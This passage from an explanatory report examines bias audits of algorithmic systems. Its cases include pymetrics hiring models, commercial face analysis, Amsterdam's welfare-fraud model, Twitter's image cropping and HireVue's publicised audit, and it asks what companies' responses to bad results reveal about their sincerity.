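The example exaggerates how far disparities cancelled out at pymetrics, since very few positions disadvantaged white applicants. Dilution is a more realistic explanation. Suppose a vendor screens equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B for each of ten jobs. It selects 60% of group A for every job, but 57% of group B for nine jobs and 30% for the tenth. The impact ratio is 0.95 for each of the nine jobs and 0.50 for the tenth, and the pooled ratio is 0.905. These figures are close to what the researchers found for Black applicants, who had a pooled ratio of 0.90 and faced adverse impact in about a tenth of the positions tested.

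Pooling can also make a fair vendor look biased. Suppose one job selects 80% of applicants from every group and another selects 20%. If 300 people from group A apply for the first job and 100 for the second, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 65% for A and 35% for B. The impact ratio is 0.54, although neither job treats the groups differently. A vendor with a bad pooled ratio therefore has good reason to want job-by-job figures, as its critics do.

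Bommasani and colleagues found that even combining positions by broad occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. In business and financial jobs, for example, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.834, although 13.9% of the positions tested had adverse impact against them. New York City allows records from several employers to be pooled, which could hide adverse impact in the same way.

### Why models that passed could fail in use

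pymetrics did test every model separately before release, so pooling cannot be the whole explanation. The release test used the reference sample, whereas the 2026 study used the people who actually applied. A model might select 60% of one group and 54% of another in the reference sample, for a ratio of 0.90. If the applicants for a particular finance job play the games differently, the same model might select 75% and 55% of them, for a ratio of 0.73.

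The number of positions per model may also have mattered. The records contain 555 models for 1,746 positions, or about three positions per model. A company that checked each model after release, but combined the results for all of that model's positions, could have missed a disparity in one of them.

The models may have disadvantaged some groups because of how pymetrics trained them. In an interview with Smith (2026), published as *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, guessed that behaviour in the games was a stand-in for race. One game measures risk-taking by having applicants inflate balloons, and Bana pointed out that a risk may look very different to someone living in poverty. She added that the staff whose play the models learned to recognise were probably not very diverse. The study did not test either explanation.

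The results also do not prove unlawful discrimination. An employer can defend a test that is related to the job, and the researchers had no independent measure of whether people who did well in the games did well at work. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served employers equally well. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none, so US employment law probably did not cover some of the positions. Other vendors may have better or worse results, especially those that screen CVs instead of using games.

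### Applicants rejected everywhere

The researchers also checked whether the same individuals were rejected each time they applied. Comparisons between groups would not reveal this, because a vendor could treat every group equally in every job and still reject the same people. pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two companies could receive the same score from both.

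Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected rate from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was still significantly higher. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, but that is only about 20 people.

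Some of this agreement would occur with separate vendors too, because employers who want similar skills will tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how much of the agreement came from the shared vendor. They compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies' decisions were consistent with statistical independence, but the economists had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which removed the main reason for employers to agree. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that having a single vendor caused the extra rejections.

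In a simulation of 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. An applicant whom pymetrics rejected for every job they applied to could therefore have been recommended for other jobs, but would have had to know which ones to try.

### What the records say about the company's sincerity

pymetrics gave the researchers four years of records and no power to veto their findings. The agreement allowed it 30 days to review a paper and remove confidential information. This is good evidence of a sincere commitment, because such access is riskier for a firm that knows it has something to hide. A firm interested only in publicity could have stopped after the 2020 audit, which it had passed. Bana told Smith that she had expected the company's algorithms to be "an example of best practice".

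The strongest counterevidence is that pymetrics held the same records as the researchers and could have done the same calculation. The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants averaged nearly 490 applications from Black candidates, so small numbers were not generally an obstacle. The company's promised "frequent checks" should have found many of these disparities.

Pymetrics may have found some of the failing models. If it replaced one after a year, the earlier rejections would still count against that position in the four-year data. It may also have checked at the wrong level, or less often than it said. The published evidence does not show which of these happened, because the 2020 audit excluded the checks and the 2026 study examined applicants' results, not the company's procedures. The figures are equally consistent with carelessness, an honest mistake about the law,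 or cynicism.

A better test is what the company does about the affected positions now that researchers have identified the problem. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver bought pymetrics in August 2022 and did not respond to a request for comment. Not responding is weak evidence. Even a full response would mainly show the new owner's commitment, since the managers who made the original promises may have left.

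Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early audits of hiring systems, concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own. The later findings about pymetrics support that view. The auditors answered the questions they had agreed to, and a client could easily have thought "passed" applied to its own applicants. An audit that also covered a random sample of positions in use would have cost more but could have found the disparities years earlier.

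Publishing the results may also discourage other vendors from cooperating. pymetrics received damaging headlines because it shared its data, while a vendor with worse ratios that gave no outside researchers access received none. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Under such a rule, granting access would no longer be a sign of sincerity, but outsiders could check every vendor.

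### Naming companies in public

The best-known evidence that publishing a bias test can change products comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial systems that classified people in photographs as male or female. The systems came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The study used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone.

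Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. As with pymetrics, an overall average concealed the problem in IBM's system, which was wrong about 12% of the time overall but about 35% of the time for darker-skinned women.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. It added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested or named.

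| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved greatly within months, and the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, had higher error rates than any of them. If technical progress across the industry were the only cause, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. But nobody had measured those two earlier, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name. For both reasons, the comparison is suggestive but weaker evidence than an experiment.

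The follow-up used the same photographs as the first study, so some of the improvement could have come from tuning the systems to pictures of that kind. New photographs taken in different conditions would have been a harder test. Sincere and embarrassed companies both had good reason to fix a fault that the whole industry was discussing, so the results also cannot show which kind a company was. Darker-skinned women benefited from the lower error rates whatever the companies' motives.

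Public pressure is harder to apply to hiring software. Anyone with an account could send photographs to the face analysis systems, and there was little dispute about the right answers. Researchers usually cannot query a hiring model without buying it, and they rarely know which rejected applicants would have done the job well. They also need each employer's records to find a disparity in a particular position.

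### Checking the outcome instead of the prediction

Outsiders did have records of what happened to people in the case of the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used a large hospital's data on patients' risk scores, medical costs and illnesses. They needed the illness records to detect the bias, which would not have been visible from the scores and costs alone.

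The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-care programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The researchers contacted the developer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This trial used existing records, so it does not show how many patients later received better care. But the developer did reproduce an embarrassing result and help look for a remedy, and a similar response from Harver would also be informative.

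Outsiders also produced the findings about Facebook's job advertisements, and they needed much less access. Global Witness placed advertisements for real vacancies without asking Facebook to favour men or women. It then read the statistics Facebook gives any advertiser about who saw an advertisement. The Dutch equality authority ruled on the results in February 2025 and the French one in October. Neither decision is legally binding, so Meta could dispute the findings and did not have to change its system.

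The French figures are a real example of disparities that would cancel out if pooled. If equal numbers of people saw the advertisements for preschool teachers (93% women) and mechanics (6% women), women made up 49.5% of the combined audience.

An employer's bias audit would miss this kind of disparity because it starts with the people who applied. Suppose 94 men and 6 women apply for the mechanic's job after seeing the advertisement, and the employer's software selects 47 of the men and 3 of the women. Half of each group is selected, so the impact ratio is 1, but the audit does not count the women who never learned about the vacancy.

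## Case reports of organisations that acted on a test, or advertised one

What managers did when they first saw a bad result is better evidence of whether they meant their promises than outcome data, which show how a system treated people but seldom how managers responded. Their response is on the public record for a few systems. Amsterdam abandoned a model for checking welfare applications, and Twitter stopped automatically cropping most photographs. HireVue, a hiring software company, publicised an audit that critics thought too narrow to support its announcement.

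### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It had just emerged that Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to profile people claiming childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year. The city stated in a public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

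The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 details, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. An applicant with a high score could face a home visit or demands for bank statements. The city left out sex, nationality and age, but it trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which could reflect caseworkers' prejudices.

The city tested the model itself. It chose to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

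| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was less fair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and to Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. No realistic model could have equalised all four measures with base rates that different. The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation, so part of the difference in base rates may come from bias.

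The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers for bias, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch citizenship.

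To repair the model, the city reweighted the training data, which means giving some past cases more influence than others. It gave less weight to non-Western nationals whose applications had needed investigation and to Western nationals whose applications had not, and more weight to everyone else. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and details typical of non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals. But the gap in the table's last measure grew substantially, as did a gap the city had not looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants.

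Some people the city consulted thought no bias score could justify the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

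In a pilot from June to August 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding errors. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but the low cut-off does not readily explain why the bias reversed.

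Chance could explain some of the reversal. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the probability would be about 4%. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city therefore required evidence that the model was fair instead of waiting for proof that it was biased, much as the draft European standard would.

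In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam gave up several years' work after a bad result, which is good evidence of commitment. But the model had also failed at its main task, so the city sacrificed less than it would have by dropping a model that worked. Groot Wassink later told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm, so he may have acted partly to avoid a scandal.

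Applicants did not clearly benefit, because the city returned to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but, according to the Pulitzer Center, has postponed it several times. The delay is evidence against a general commitment to fair treatment, since the city acted much faster on a bad result about software than on one about its own employees.

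The city was more open than most. It promptly gave reporters the model's code and ran their analyses for them on confidential records it could not legally share. The reporters had to trust the totals it sent back, and some of these differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

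### Twitter's image cropping

From 2018 Twitter (now X) used an algorithm to crop photographs for display. The algorithm was trained on eye-tracking data to predict which parts of a picture people look at first, and it centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted an example in which it favoured his white face over a Black colleague's, and many other users then ran their own tests.

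Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested its cropping algorithm before launch and that the analyses had not shown racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published its method at the time, and promised to test more rigorously, share the findings and rely less on automatic cropping.

The earlier test had put two faces in one image and recorded which one the algorithm selected, with 200 trials for each pair of groups. A test of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it could easily miss a small bias. An honest company could therefore have believed its algorithm was unbiased.

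Twitter's own researchers repeated the analysis on a larger dataset. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported the results as differences from demographic parity, under which each face would have a 50% chance of selection:

- 8% in favour of women over men
- 4% in favour of white people over Black people
- 7% in favour of white women over Black women
- 2% in favour of white men over Black men

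Users had also complained that the algorithm cropped pictures to women's chests or legs. The researchers found no evidence of this in a sample of 100 images of each sex. About three in 100 crops missed the head, and those centred on things such as the number on a sports shirt.

Twitter published the analysis in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) and released the code. Prabhu criticised the paper in *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"* but praised the code release for letting outsiders reproduce the results and run further experiments. Outside researchers tested Twitter's, Google's and Apple's cropping in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*.

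Twitter chose not to adjust the algorithm to remove the differences. It decided that people should crop their own pictures, since even a perfectly balanced algorithm would take that choice away from them. In May 2021, eight months after the complaints, its phone apps began showing photographs of standard proportions in full. The withdrawal was partial, and the company was still working on its website that September.

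Twitter then invited the public to find more faults in a week-long "bias bounty" that summer, modelled on the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. Entrants could examine the code and compete for prizes of $500 to $3,500. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the winning entries showed that the algorithm favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces, rarely chose people in wheelchairs, favoured emojis with lighter skin, and was more likely to show English text than Arabic script. Twitter's analysis had compared only men with women and Black people with white people, so the entrants found problems that its staff had not measured.

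The rules had a weakness that also affects many bias tests. Faults that affected more people earned more points, which discouraged research on small groups. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, gave transgender people as an example.

Publishing all this damaged Twitter's reputation. One headline after the contest read "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic, researchers find". The company gave up little else. The prizes totalled $7,000, and users liked seeing whole photographs. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* pointed out that the cropping algorithm was relatively unimportant and outsiders could already have tested it by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the algorithms that choose posts or advertisements would have been a harder test of the company's commitment.

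Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team responsible, hoped to make the contest a permanent programme. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed the whole team in mass layoffs, as VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter* reported. The dismissals don't show that the earlier work was insincere, because different people were in charge by then. But the work had depended on one team and the executives who supported it, and a customer or regulator who relied on it to predict Twitter's conduct would have been wrong within about 18 months.

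### HireVue's publicised audit

HireVue's software scores job applicants from recorded interviews and short games. In 2019 the company published ethical principles for AI and appointed an expert advisory board. It also faced criticism for analysing applicants' faces, including a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission from the privacy group EPIC (2021).

HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one of its products in spring 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In the case it examined, the employer interviewed the highest-scoring applicants, rejected the lowest-scoring and had a person review the rest.

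The auditors asked HireVue's staff, a customer and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the product could fail them. They then reviewed the company's documents on how it built and tested its models. According to those documents, HireVue would not release an assessment if a group's impact ratio was clearly below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Engler (2021) pointed out in *We're using AI more and more for hiring* that the auditors did not analyse HireVue's data or models.

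ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its work also revealed that the software, which set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, did so more often for minority candidates, who gave more very short answers. HireVue responded by having the algorithm score short answers too. That closed the gap in human review, but it does not show whether the candidates got better or fairer scores. ORCAA relied on HireVue's statement that it had made this and other changes.

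HireVue (2021) announced the result in a January press release. ORCAA's report was about one group of products, and its sentence began "The assessments". HireVue changed this to "[HireVue] assessments", which a reader could take to mean all of them. HireVue did say that the auditors had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", and that the audit did not cover the custom assessments HireVue builds to predict things such as sales.

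HireVue told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that it had published the report and had said in the release that the audit covered one scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that the company had been open to any type of audit and had not limited the auditors' access. Engler, however, wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations (*The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, reposted by Low, 2021). O'Neil declined to comment.

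Jake Appel of ORCAA defended the narrow scope in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*. He argued that auditors need a particular setting to understand what could be unfair about a tool, so the remedy for a narrow audit is more audits rather than shallower ones. His argument is a good defence of the audit but not of the press release. HireVue also made it harder to compare the press release with the audit report by requiring anyone who downloaded the report to agree not to share it. Zuloaga said the company wanted people to read the report but not copy it or quote it "haphazardly".

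Frida Polli, chief executive of the rival pymetrics, complained that "nobody confirmed anything" in HireVue's audit. The auditors of pymetrics did examine code and data, but they too missed the disparities that researchers later found among its applicants.

ORCAA considered the voluntary audit evidence that HireVue cared about fairness, since most companies commission none. This inference is reasonable but limited, because the audit produced no result that forced HireVue to choose between fairness and sales. It therefore could not show which the company would put first.

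HireVue announced in the same release that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments in early 2020, while older ones kept it until their annual review. By the company's own account, the feature no longer added much to its predictions, so it lost little by removing it. Engler also reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the board's expert on AI fairness, had resigned in 2019 over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis.

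In January 2023 HireVue hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, to test its algorithms for bias by race, sex and combinations of the two (HireVue, 2023). This was closer to what the critics had wanted, but New York City had already passed its law, and HireVue's customers there would soon need such audits.

### Language model developers

No developer appears to have publicly delayed or withheld a language model because of a bias test. The nearest recent example is OpenAI's test of political bias. Along with more favourable results, OpenAI reported that its models showed "moderate bias" in response to emotionally charged prompts. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but it kept the models on sale.

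Anthropic conceded similarly little by publishing a political bias ranking that two competitors narrowly led. A developer would give stronger evidence if it reported that a new model was more biased than its predecessor and delayed the release until it had fixed the problem.

### Cases that stay private

A few case reports cannot show how often organisations act on bad results, partly because only some cases get reported. Reporters chose Amsterdam because it had taken unusual care, and they wanted to see whether even a careful city could build a fair model. HireVue attracted attention because its announcement was controversial. A company that finds a modest gap, fixes it before launch and never mentions it is unlikely to appear in the news.

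Some organisations also drop biased systems in private. Amazon discovered that its tool for analysing CVs was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only a few years later, from a Reuters investigation. Engler observed that people remember that Amazon built a sexist algorithm but may forget that the company itself found the fault and scrapped the project. Other companies could conclude that they are better off not testing their systems for bias.

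O'Neil told The Markup that companies' lawyers often worry that if an audit finds a problem the company cannot fix, the company can no longer claim ignorance. She said this was the most common reason she fails to get a job. The public record therefore omits both companies that quietly did the right thing and companies that avoided finding out whether they had a problem, and outsiders cannot tell which group is larger.
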